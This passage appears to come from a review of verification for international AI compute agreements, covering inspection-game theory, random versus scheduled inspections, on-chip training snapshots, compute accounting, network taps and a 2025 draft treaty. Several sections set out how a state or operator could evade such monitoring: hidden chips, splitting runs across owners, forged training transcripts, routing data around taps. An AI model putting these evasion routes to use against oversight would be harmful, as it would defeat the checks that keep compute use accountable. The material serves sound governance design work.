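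Von Stengel also lets the prover violate several times for different rewards, as a state might if it stole nuclear material in stages until it had enough for a bomb. The verifier's best probabilities don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because a verifier usually doesn't know that number. The result requires the penalty for each violation to be proportional to the reward, and it assumes that the verifier can't detect a violation on a later visit.

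### Deterrence and commitment

In Dresher's scoring, the verifier gains from catching a violator, but a real inspectorate would rather have no violation. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) lists deterrence first among an inspectorate's aims, followed by detecting violations with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible.

The basic condition for deterrence is simple. If an undetected breach is worth g to the prover and detection would cost it L, a breach has an expected value of (1 − P)g − PL, where P is the detection probability. The prover does better to comply if

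P > g/(g + L)

Random annual visits have a 22% chance of catching a three-month run, so the penalty has to be more than three and a half times the gain to deter one. If the penalty is only a tenth of the gain, the chance of detection, P, has to exceed 91%. If the annual date is known, P is 0% and no penalty is enough. These thresholds assume that the prover is indifferent to risk and correct about P, and both assumptions may be wrong.

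Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the penalties a state faces for a violation when no court can fine it. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. More accurate inspections do not make any of these more likely. If a government expects its rivals to protest and then carry on as before, L is small and even very frequent visits may not deter it.

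Michael Maschler rewrote Dresher's game in 1966 so that a caught violation leaves both sides worse off than compliance would have. He also let the verifier move first by announcing its inspection probability and committing to it. Von Stengel describes the mechanism as a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period whether inspectors go, with odds that the prover can check. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this commitment inspector leadership and argues that it applies naturally to inspection.

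If the verifier in the two-period game loses half a point when it catches a violation, its average score without commitment is −2/3. If it announces a one-in-three chance of a visit in the first period, the prover does equally well by complying or violating, and a slightly higher chance makes complying better. The prover then complies as long as the visit is unused, and the verifier's average improves to −1/3. The verifier still loses whenever the random draw puts the visit in the first period, because the prover then violates in the second.

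That remaining loss arises because the prover can count down a limited number of inspections. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public device to draw inspections at random, so that they never run out.

Committing to an inspection schedule is hard because a verifier that expects compliance has no immediate reason to pay for a visit. If it skips visits and the prover notices, deterrence fails. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study a verifier that cannot commit and relies on its continuing relationship with the prover. They find that it can achieve the highest possible compliance by visiting at fixed intervals and suspending visits while the prover reports itself out of compliance. Fixed dates make a skipped visit obvious to both sides, while under random timing the prover could attribute the gap to chance.

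### When predictable visits are better

Two later models address whether inspections should be random even when the verifier can commit. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality shifts at random, and the firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. The firm faces no fines, and its earnings depend on its reputation, which is the public's belief about its quality. Each inspection publicly reveals the true quality. The regulator wants full effort at all times.

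Because quality persists, effort today pays off only if quality is still high at the next inspection. The firm therefore discounts a future inspection at a rate s, the sum of its ordinary discount rate and the chance per unit of time that quality changes. It works hard only if the average of e^(−sT), where T is the time until the next inspection, stays above a threshold that depends on how costly effort is. On a fixed schedule, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away.

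If s is 1 per year and the threshold is 0.5, fixed inspections must come every 8.3 months to keep the firm working. Random inspections with a constant chance need to come only every 12 months on average, which means about 30% fewer visits. A fixed schedule needs more visits because the firm's incentive to work grows stronger than necessary as each date approaches. Varas and colleagues show that a constant chance of inspection is the cheapest policy when the regulator cares only about keeping the firm working.

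Their result changes when the regulator also values the information itself, as a school inspectorate might if parents use its reports to choose schools. The regulator learns little from an inspection soon after the last one, so it gains by waiting. If inspections are cheap enough, fixed dates are best. Otherwise the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection, inspects a fraction of firms when the holiday ends, and moves the rest to a pool in which every firm faces a constant chance of inspection.

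An inspection holiday is safe in their model because the effects of slack behaviour tend to persist. A holiday would be unsafe for a cluster that can complete a forbidden training run in three months and then return to permitted work, unless the run left lasting traces. Holidays suit conditions that change slowly, such as whether the operator still has the declared chips.

Ball and Knoepfle study the same question for an agent who works on a project and can secretly shirk. The project ends in either a breakthrough, which only work can produce, or a breakdown, which only shirking can cause. In their basic model, an inspection reveals any past shirking, however long ago it happened, and the employer ends the project if there was any. The best timing depends on the type of task. If the main task is innovation, meaning that work does more to bring about a breakthrough than to prevent a breakdown,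 inspections should come at fixed intervals. If it is maintenance, as for a guard at a nuclear plant or a bank managing its risks, they should come at random, with the same chance at every moment.

The best inspection schedule depends on how long a shirker expects the project to last. On an innovation task, shirking delays the breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running when a fixed inspection arrives, and even a distant date can deter shirking. On a maintenance task, shirking may cause a breakdown that ends the project before a distant inspection. Such an inspection is then a weaker deterrent, so the employer needs some chance of an early one.

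When shirking does not affect how long the project lasts, fixed and random inspections do equally well in this model. Evidence never disappears in the model, so surprise has no value of its own, which matches the effect of lasting traces in the earlier table. Ball and Knoepfle also study inspections that can miss past shirking. A second visit soon after a pass is then likely to produce the same result, which favours spacing visits out. Fixed intervals also become best for some maintenance tasks, and where random visits remain best, they begin only after a period with no inspections.

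Keeping a model's filters switched on or its weights secure looks more like maintenance than innovation, so by this reasoning, random visits suit most of what a verifier would inspect. But neither timing model was built for AI systems, and both assume that the verifier knows how tempting a violation is.

### Assets that change at different speeds

A verifier also has to divide its visits between assets that seldom change, such as a settled cluster, and assets that change often, such as a model that its developer updates every few weeks. Search engines face a similar problem. They keep copies of web pages, the pages change without warning, and a program called a crawler can revisit only so many each day.

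Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, defined measures of how up to date such copies are and tested revisiting policies on data collected from 270 websites over more than four months. One natural measure, freshness, is the share of copies that match the live page at a given moment. If a page changes at random λ times a year and the crawler visits it f times a year at even intervals, its average freshness is

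(f/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/f))

It seems natural to visit each page in proportion to how often it changes, but the formula gives a different answer. Suppose a verifier has 20 assets that change once a year, 20 that change nine times a year, and 20 visits a year to divide among them:

| How the visits are divided | Average freshness |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the rate of change | 10% |
| Equally | 24% |
| All to the slow assets | 32% |

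The record stays correct for only about six weeks after a visit to a fast-changing asset, but for much longer after a visit to a slow-changing one. In this example, visiting the fast-changing assets becomes worthwhile only once each slow-changing asset receives about 1.8 visits a year.

Under the formula for accidental faults, by contrast, an asset that fails four times as often should receive twice as many visits. The two results agree when visits are more frequent than changes, because each visit then still provides a long period of certainty. They differ when an asset changes many times between visits.

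Web pages are a poor model of a prover in that they do not react to the crawler. If inspectors stopped inspecting fast-changing assets, an operator could escape inspection by making harmless changes every week. Freshness also counts every outdated record equally, but a model that has gained a dangerous ability matters far more than one with a new tone of voice. Even for web pages, the assumption that changes arrive at random is only approximately true. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental* cites a study finding that most pages change during American working hours.

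A visit may also reveal little about how fast an asset changes. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) points out that a crawler may learn only whether a page has changed since the last visit, not how many times. The paper cites an estimate that up to 53% of crawling by major search engines goes to pages that have not changed. It therefore uses signals that suggest when a page has changed, though some are wrong.

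For deployed models, the corresponding signal is a developer's notice that it has updated the model, which would trigger a re-examination. The verifier then doesn't have to guess when a model has changed, but it depends on the developer to report the change. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers would have to tell evaluators when a trigger occurs, and that the two sides may disagree about whether it warrants a new review or how broad that review should be. Some random visits to models with no reported change would test whether developers are reporting every update.

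### Proving that a selection was random

Under random selection, an operator visited three times in a year may believe that the verifier is harassing it, and a rival state may believe that the verifier is sparing its friends. *Unpredictable Sampling*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a port that tests one crate from a shipment of fruit and finds a dangerous pest. The fruit rots while the authorities hold the ship and impose a temporary embargo. Later tests find no other infested crate, and the authorities admit that an anonymous caller told them which one to open.

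NIST's remedy is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes random numbers with a time stamp and a signature. To use one for clusters, the two sides agree on a numbered list of clusters and a rule that turns a beacon value into a selection. They also agree on which future value they will use, so the verifier cannot influence the selection and the prover cannot prepare for it. When the beacon publishes that value, anyone can apply the rule and check that the verifier chose the right clusters.

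If the selection depends only on the beacon value, though, the operators can learn who has been selected at the same moment as the inspectors. A verifier that wants surprise can add a secret number. Before the beacon value appears, it publishes a hash of the secret, which fixes the number without revealing it. It then combines the secret with the beacon value to make the selection, and reveals the secret after the visits. The operators can then check the hash, repeat the calculation, and see whether the verifier skipped any visit that the draw required. Being able to detect skipped visits supports the commitment that Maschler's game depends on. The rules must require the verifier to reveal the secret every round, or it could discard draws it disliked.

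Both sides also have to trust the beacon. A state that distrusts an American agency could ask that the draw combine values from several beacons run by different countries, so that no single operator could predict the result. A verifier could still make for-cause inspections outside the draw, but it could no longer present them as routine.

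## Design studies for AI compute: chips, data centres and workloads

The calculations so far assume that an inspector who reaches a cluster where a breach took place has some chance of recognising it. Forbidden training is hard to recognise because it runs on the same chips as permitted training and leaves them looking the same afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed storing evidence of training on every chip that takes part, and calculated how many chips inspectors would then have to check. Later designs apply random inspection to whole buildings or to records of computing jobs. None of these designs has been put into practice, so every detection probability below comes from a calculation.

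### Snapshots on the chip

A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, and training updates every chip's share at each step. Under Shavit's proposal, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would interrupt the work at random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's examples. It would copy the chip's share of the weights to the operator's storage and compute a hash of that copy. The hash would stay on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just before the interruption.

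In each round, the verifier draws chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. Inspectors visit the data centre, or the operator brings the servers to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. An attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but Shavit argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection.

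The operator then has to account for each hash with a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and the saved checkpoints. The verifier picks a few segments of the transcript and, for each, repeats the training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result is close to the next. The two sides would do this on a sealed cluster that they both trust, so that the operator's data stays private. Because a genuine transcript describes the whole run, the verifier can detect a run that used thousands of chips from just one of them.

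### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors need to check in each round:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Detection probability over the whole run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 10^26 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
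| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips on the list | 10 million |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a round, in days | 30 |

The values in the right-hand column are illustrative and do not come from Shavit. The run needs H/a, or about 1.16 million, chip-days. Spread over a year, that takes 3,171 chips, which is 0.032% of the list. After 30 days of training, a chip has a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of holding at least one snapshot, so a single inspection has about a 0.030% chance of finding evidence. By the same reasoning as for clusters, inspectors need about 7,600 inspections for a 90% chance of finding evidence on at least one chip. Multiplying by the last factor, Tm/T, spreads these inspections over the year at 628 a round.

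The formula in the body of the paper correctly makes s a minimum, but the inequality in the appendix that derives the formula is reversed.

Shavit's own table covers six real and projected training runs. One of the projections, labelled Chinchilla-280B, is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that would keep 314 H100s busy for a year. For a 90% chance of catching it, the table gives these figures:

| Chips the prover owns | Inspections a year |
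|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

The caption gives T as 30 days, but the figures follow from a one-year run with 30-day rounds. The number of inspections grows almost in proportion to the number of chips owned, because the run uses a smaller share of a larger stock of chips.

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the current stock, about twice the 10 million in the example. If each performed like an H100, catching the 10^26 FLOP run would take about 15,400 inspections a year instead of 7,600. Faster chips would require more inspections because a run needs fewer of them. If the average chip did twice the work of an H100, the number would be about 30,900 a year.

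Even these samples are a tiny part of the stock. At 7,600 inspections a year, a full rotation through 10 million chips would take about 1,300 years, so it makes almost no difference here whether inspectors rotate through the chips or draw a new random sample each time. Inspectors rely on the run being large and do not try to inspect every chip.

The 90% chance of detection also builds up slowly. Each 30-day round has only a 17% chance of finding the year-long run, and inspectors may find it near the end. The formula also assumes that a snapshot proves a violation, but one taken before the run passes the legal limit does not, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach at least twice the limit, and H measures the work done after passing the limit. To catch a run earlier, Shavit suggests setting the target at a fraction of H and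 sampling chips "on a rolling basis", though halving the target doubles the number of inspections.

Each snapshot briefly stops a chip, and other chips in the run may have to wait for it, so operators would want few snapshots. Taking one every hundred days instead of every ten would cut the interruptions to a tenth. A chip would then have a 26% chance of holding evidence after a month, and the example would need about 28,000 inspections, less than four times as many as with a snapshot every ten days.

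### The estimate of 232 inspectors

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for training runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the world stock in 2022, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a year-long run with 90% probability would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit supposes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators brought them to a central place.

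With 20.2 million such chips, the same method gives about 470 inspectors. This assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which no trial has tested. At 250 chips a year, the inspectorate would have to be four times as large. The estimate also leaves out the staff who would check the transcripts.

Travel may be a bigger difficulty than the number of chips. The formula treats every inspected chip as an independent draw, but the chips used in a training run tend to be in the same place. Suppose 10 million chips are spread evenly across 1,000 data centres, and the 10^26 FLOP run is in one of them. A random draw of 628 chips would send inspectors to about 470 data centres every month. If they instead checked 63 chips at each of ten data centres, the detection probability over the year would fall from 90% to about 12%. They would almost certainly find the run if they visited the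 right data centre, but they would have only a 1% chance of visiting it each month. Moving the selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, keeps the sample random without hundreds of site visits, but operators would have to remove and ship servers every month.

### Ways to escape the sample

**Fewer chips for longer.** A prover might use fewer chips so that inspectors are less likely to pick one. But the run then lasts longer and passes through more rounds of inspection. If it takes k times as long, the detection probability becomes

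1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

where b is the share of the prover's chips that the original run would use, and s here is the total number of inspections over the original run. Shavit tested values of k up to 100 and of b up to 0.2, and the detection probability never fell by as much as 5%. At b = 0.2, for example, stretching the run to a hundred times its length lowers detection from 90% to 87%.

However, stretching a run delays detection. If the prover spreads the one-year run over two years, inspectors have only a 68% chance of finding it within the first year, but the project also takes twice as long.

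Detection becomes more likely if a prover finishes a run quickly on many chips in the hope that most of them hold no snapshot. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips for 30 days. On average the firmware takes 3,000 snapshots, three per chip, and about 950 chips end up with at least one. If the prover uses 10,000 chips for three days, the firmware still takes 3,000 snapshots on average, but they are spread over about 2,600 chips, so inspectors have more chips that hold a snapshot to find. Shavit proves this in general, assuming that the hashes stay on the chips until the inspectors come.

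**Several owners acting together.** Suppose 100 companies with 100,000 chips each split the Chinchilla-280B run, each contributing about three chips. An inspectorate that checks 771 chips at one company, enough to catch the run if that company did it alone, has about a 2% chance of finding it. Shavit therefore treats all owners as one prover with 10 million chips, which raises the requirement to the 77,200 inspections shown in the table. A government could order its companies to cooperate like this, so an international verifier would have to plan for it. Shavit expects that only the very largest runs would be practical to catch under these conditions.

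**Hidden chips.** Shavit would start the chip directory at the factories so that chips don't go missing from it. Efficient training chips need to be made at the 14-nanometre scale or below, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could do that. Monitors would follow each chip from the plant to its owner, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out an owner hiding 10,000 to 100,000 of the chips already sold (see the section on sampling theory). At full speed, 10,000 H100s could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in under four months. Real training wastes some capacity, but even at half speed the run would take less than eight months. Shavit concedes that if some chips are unmonitored, the system cannot reliably detect runs below a certain size. On these figures, that size could be above 10^26 FLOP.

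The system needs chips that run only approved firmware, can prove which version they are running, and cannot return to an older version without logging. Many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Firmware restrictions have some precedent, since Nvidia used them to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish neural network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and accepts that some chips would have to be exempt for now. If 1% of the 10 million chips in the example were exempt, those 100,000 chips could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in 12 days. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that provers had agreed to have monitored.

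The formula assumes that the verifier can always tell which run produced a snapshot, but a forged transcript could mislead the verifier. Shavit bases the transcript check on "Proof-of-Learning", a method for proving who trained a model, and reports that other researchers have found ways to fool it. A determined prover is even harder to catch, because the prover knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself.

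Shavit offers partial defences against forgery. An operator might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so the rules could require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. The operator could also record a hash of its training data on the chip before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is harder when a model generates its data during training, as in much reinforcement learning. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. If the verifier detected forgeries only half the time, the example would need about 15,300 inspections instead of 7,600, and no number would be enough if one kind of forgery always escaped detection.

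**A falling threshold.** As algorithms improve, a rule aimed at a capability has to lower its FLOP limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. Applied to the example, with the stock fixed at 10 million H100s and 1,000 inspections per inspector, that gives:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
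|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,600 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 22,900 | 23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 68,800 | 69 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 206,000 | 206 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 619,000 | 619 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The same draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. The draft proposes banning research that would make training much more efficient, and checking compliance by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Chip inspections cannot detect this research until someone uses the results. Shavit replies that the runs of most concern may be those near the frontier, which keep growing and should remain detectable with few samples. That helps if the danger comes from the newest models, but not if society still needs to restrict a capability that has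 come to need little computing.

### Counts, cameras and accounts for whole sites

Random chip inspection is impractical under a very low compute limit. A 10^24 FLOP run needs only 32 H100s for a year. If there were 10 million chips, inspectors would have to check about 764,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching it. Watching whole sites is therefore more useful when the limit is low.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* begins with measures that need no new technology. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras would mainly ensure that declared chips do not leave, which provides continuity of knowledge between counts. In a more advanced version, each chip would prove its approximate location by responding to signals from servers around the world. The delay in each response limits how far the chip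 can be from that server. But an attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

To check what the chips are doing, the verifier could exclude sites too small for a large training run and monitor the rest. The report warns that this may fail under a ban, because a cheater would have reason to spread a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. The verifier may therefore need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

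For the sites that remain, the report describes "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A 10^26 FLOP run takes about 28 million chip-hours at full speed, which would take more than six years to accumulate at that rate. A 10^24 FLOP run takes about 280,000, less than one month's unexplained total. The method is much more convincing for a high limit than a low one, and a prover with many sites could combine small gaps from each. According to the report, it is difficult to show that too few chip-hours remain, but Baker and colleagues have made progress on this.

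Another approach reduces how much there is to verify by limiting what the chips can do. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions only requires small amounts of text to enter and leave. The verifier could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only a very slow connection to anything outside it. Such a group could serve a model but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then check the cabling, which is easier than reading logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as possible with minor changes to existing technology, though better methods for training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective.

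### Inspection terms in the 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes making site monitoring a legal duty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, who would check the code against a list of permitted techniques. The developer would have to hand over checkpoints on request, and the agreement's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

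Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility. Each country must submit a baseline inventory within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. The country must then update the inventory at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that the technical body can approve the transfer and inspectors can watch it. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a country can't account for a missing chip just by saying it broke.

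The draft also sets requirements for access. For example, inspectors might have to be able to reach every declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a country spreads its chips over too many places to monitor, the technical body can require it to consolidate them. This shortens the list of sites, which makes a given number of inspectors more effective.

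The articles on chips set no sampling rate or interval for repeat visits because the draft relies on continuous monitoring. Besides inspectors and cameras, the technical body may use power and network measurements, declarations of what the chips are running, and repeat runs of declared work. If these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. The burden of a weak verification method therefore falls on the prover, while under Shavit's plan the verifier would have to inspect more chips or accept a lower detection probability.

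Small clusters are the main gap. According to the commentary, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But if a prover secretly linked 63 such clusters without losing speed, they could reach 10^24 in about 12 days. The draft forbids linking them and limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to make distributed training harder. Enforcement would still depend on detecting the links, and the commentary says clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

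The draft also allows monitoring to vary by site. Sites more likely to do AI work can face closer monitoring, a form of risk weighting, while military and intelligence sites might have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. That concession may be the only way to get governments to sign, but it also gives a government that wants to cheat an obvious place to do it, because inspectors would have the least physical access to the sites it controls most tightly.

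### Re-running a random sample of the records

Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes randomly selecting records instead of chips. The design is meant for rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's electronics. It can use existing chips, so there is no need to wait for logging firmware.

The verifier installs taps on the network links that carry data into and out of a group of AI servers. Each tap computes hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the original data. Before anyone knows which parts the verifier will examine, the hashes commit the prover to a fixed record of what went in and out.

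Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers confirm that the data produces the recorded hashes, repeat the claimed computation, and check whether the result matches what the servers sent out. They then check whether the work followed the rules, for example by determining whether it was training or ordinary use and whether the model was on an approved list. The verifier learns the verdict but does not see the data.

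The prover and the verifier don't have to trust each other's computers. The sealed set contains at least three systems from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no result leaves until the systems agree on it. Fast but untrusted chips can do the heavy calculation because a small trusted device gives them only the inputs, not the prover's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

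An exact match requires the prover to record details that affect rounding, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that other hardware can then reproduce the original result bit for bit. Shavit's transcript check tolerates small differences, which a forger might exploit. If Cankaya is right, the verifier would not need that tolerance.

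Stored records also remain after a forbidden run ends, so inspectors don't have to arrive while it is under way. A prover that doesn't keep the data fails the check.

Physical inspection is still necessary because a prover could send data around the taps by radio, through the power lines or over an undeclared cable. Cankaya would have the verifier continuously monitor entrances, cabling and signals from the building, and inspect random samples of the optical splitters, sensors and seals. The rolling schedule would then apply to the monitoring equipment, while the taps would monitor the AI workloads continuously.

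### What a clean sample of records rules out

Cankaya applies the formula for very large populations to records. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false, regardless of the fleet's size.

One of Cankaya's examples uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. These proofs would replace the sealed computers if they came to need little enough computing power. In the example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) handles 17 billion requests a day. With the existing zkLLM method and a fairly small model of 13 billion parameters, 100 extra GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If no check failed that day, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules, despite having checked only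 one in 1.6 million.

Although 0.028% is a tiny share of the fleet's work, it amounts to about 4.8 million requests a day. If forbidden training took up the same share of computing time, it would occupy the equivalent of 56 GPUs. In a year at full speed, 56 H100s could perform about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the 2025 draft agreement permits in a single run. A sample this small can therefore limit large-scale misuse, but it has almost no chance of catching a single user who asks for help with a weapon.

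After 30 clean days of checks at the same rate, the upper bound falls to about 0.0009%, provided that any cheating was steady over the period. If it all happened on one day, it would not be visible in the monthly figure, and the 0.028% bound would still apply to that day.

### One failure may be enough to deter

Cankaya argues that random checks can work without catching most violations. The argument relies on the idea of a covert adversary, which wants to break the rules but only if it can still appear to comply. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, and Shavit also uses it. Unlike an open attacker, who can fail many times and try again, a covert adversary loses as soon as a single attempt is detected. A modest detection probability can therefore deter it, provided that being caught has serious consequences. Ikle's analysis of treaty violations gives reason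 to doubt that violators always face such consequences.

A verifier can improve its odds of catching a violation by combining methods, and Baker and colleagues propose several layers of verification. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching the same violation, and they fail independently, at least one will catch it 87.5% of the time. But if any trick that defeats one method also defeats the other two, the chance stays at 50%. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could also practise by building a copy of the monitoring system, testing its attacks in secret and using only those that worked every time. Cankaya still expects this to be hard, because an attack would have to get past every layer at once, each time.

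### When a mismatch may be an innocent fault

Cankaya also raises an objection to the deterrence argument. A failed check does not reveal its cause. A hash may fail to match because the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. A prover that knows it can blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught once. But if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

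Even a low fault rate produces frequent false mismatches at this scale. Suppose one check in 10,000 fails even when the prover is honest. With 11,000 checks a day, the verifier would see about one false mismatch a day on average, and only a third of days would have none. A prover that broke the rules in 0.01% of its records would add about one more mismatch a day. Over a month, the total would rise from about 33 to about 66, too large an increase to attribute to chance. But the verifier could conclude that the prover had broken the rules only if both sides had agreed beforehand that the honest failure rate was one in 10,000 rather than two in 10,000. Even then, the verifier could not tell from the total which of the 66 mismatches were violations.

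Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system before it goes into use, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides should also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more at each step until they can attribute the mismatch to a technical error or to malice. The design already specifies how to handle some failures. If the prover cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the computation gives a different result, or the sealed computers produce different results from one another, an investigation follows.

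The first part of the reply is practical and would supply the baseline that the example above needs. The second part sets out what a procedure must achieve, but not how. Cankaya treats the content of an investigation as partly political, leaves it outside the design, and asks readers what rivals would accept. More disclosure could settle many disputes, but it also threatens the privacy that made the system acceptable. A hostile verifier could deliberately cause faults, because each one can leak a small amount of information. Cankaya would therefore have the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate. Until someone works out a procedure that both sides accept, a single mismatch is a reason to investigate but falls well short of proof.

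### What has been built or tested

Nobody has tested any of these designs as a whole. Shavit describes the 2023 proposal as a high-level design with open problems, and recommends that companies practise physical chip inspections with nonprofits and governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of the methods it covers need years of research before use. The 2025 draft agreement relies on declared sites and people on site partly because it estimates that secure monitoring features on chips would take two to five more years to develop.

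Some components do exist. The table follows Cankaya's account of their state in 2026.

| Component | What exists |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products. Deutsche Börse's installation in Frankfurt uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp exchange traffic. |
| Taps that both sides can check | A published design that still needs engineering tests and trial attacks. |
| A filter for hidden signals in network traffic | A version that researchers at Rice University built on a programmable switch. Nobody has built the harder-to-alter version that a treaty would probably need. |
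| Exact repetition of a model's computation | A proof of concept by Cankaya on a model with 4 billion parameters, slow and not yet optimised. |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for language models | A demonstration on a 13-billion-parameter model, which took 803 seconds on one GPU for a text of 2,048 tokens (word fragments). |
| Sealed computers that release only a verdict | Systems from nuclear arms control that analyse warhead measurements, a far simpler task than re-running AI models. |
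| Proof that a server's memory holds nothing undeclared | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which a language model used power, temperature and similar data to tell training from ordinary use. |

According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the 2026 design, each side therefore uses its own computers, and the only shared equipment is optical parts that inspectors can examine under a microscope.

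Researchers also lack basic measurements. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre as an open question, and the cost of the taps depends on it. No one has shown whether a skilled team could run undeclared work on monitored servers and get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya proposes trial attacks of this kind from the first prototype onward.

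## Field experiments on the frequency and timing of inspections

No inspection regime for AI compute is in operation, so the closest evidence on how people respond to inspection schedules comes from other fields. Four studies isolate the effect of some part of a schedule's design. The studies of drink-driving and factory emissions were randomised trials, while those of air pollution and workplace injuries relied on schedules and selections that a government had already made.

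### Predictable dates

American counties must keep particle pollution below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for highways. Many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, because staff have to collect the filters and analyse them in a laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the sampling dates a year ahead, so anyone can look up the days when these sites won't be measuring.

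Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared pollution on monitored and unmonitored days using a NASA satellite that passes over every morning regardless of the monitoring schedule. The data run from 2001 to 2013, and the main sample covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties. The ranges below follow from the paper's standard errors.

| How often the site takes samples | Sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days | 95% range |
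|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1,193 | 1.6% | 0.8% to 2.4% |
| Every third day | 1,064 | 0.3% | −0.2% to 0.8% |
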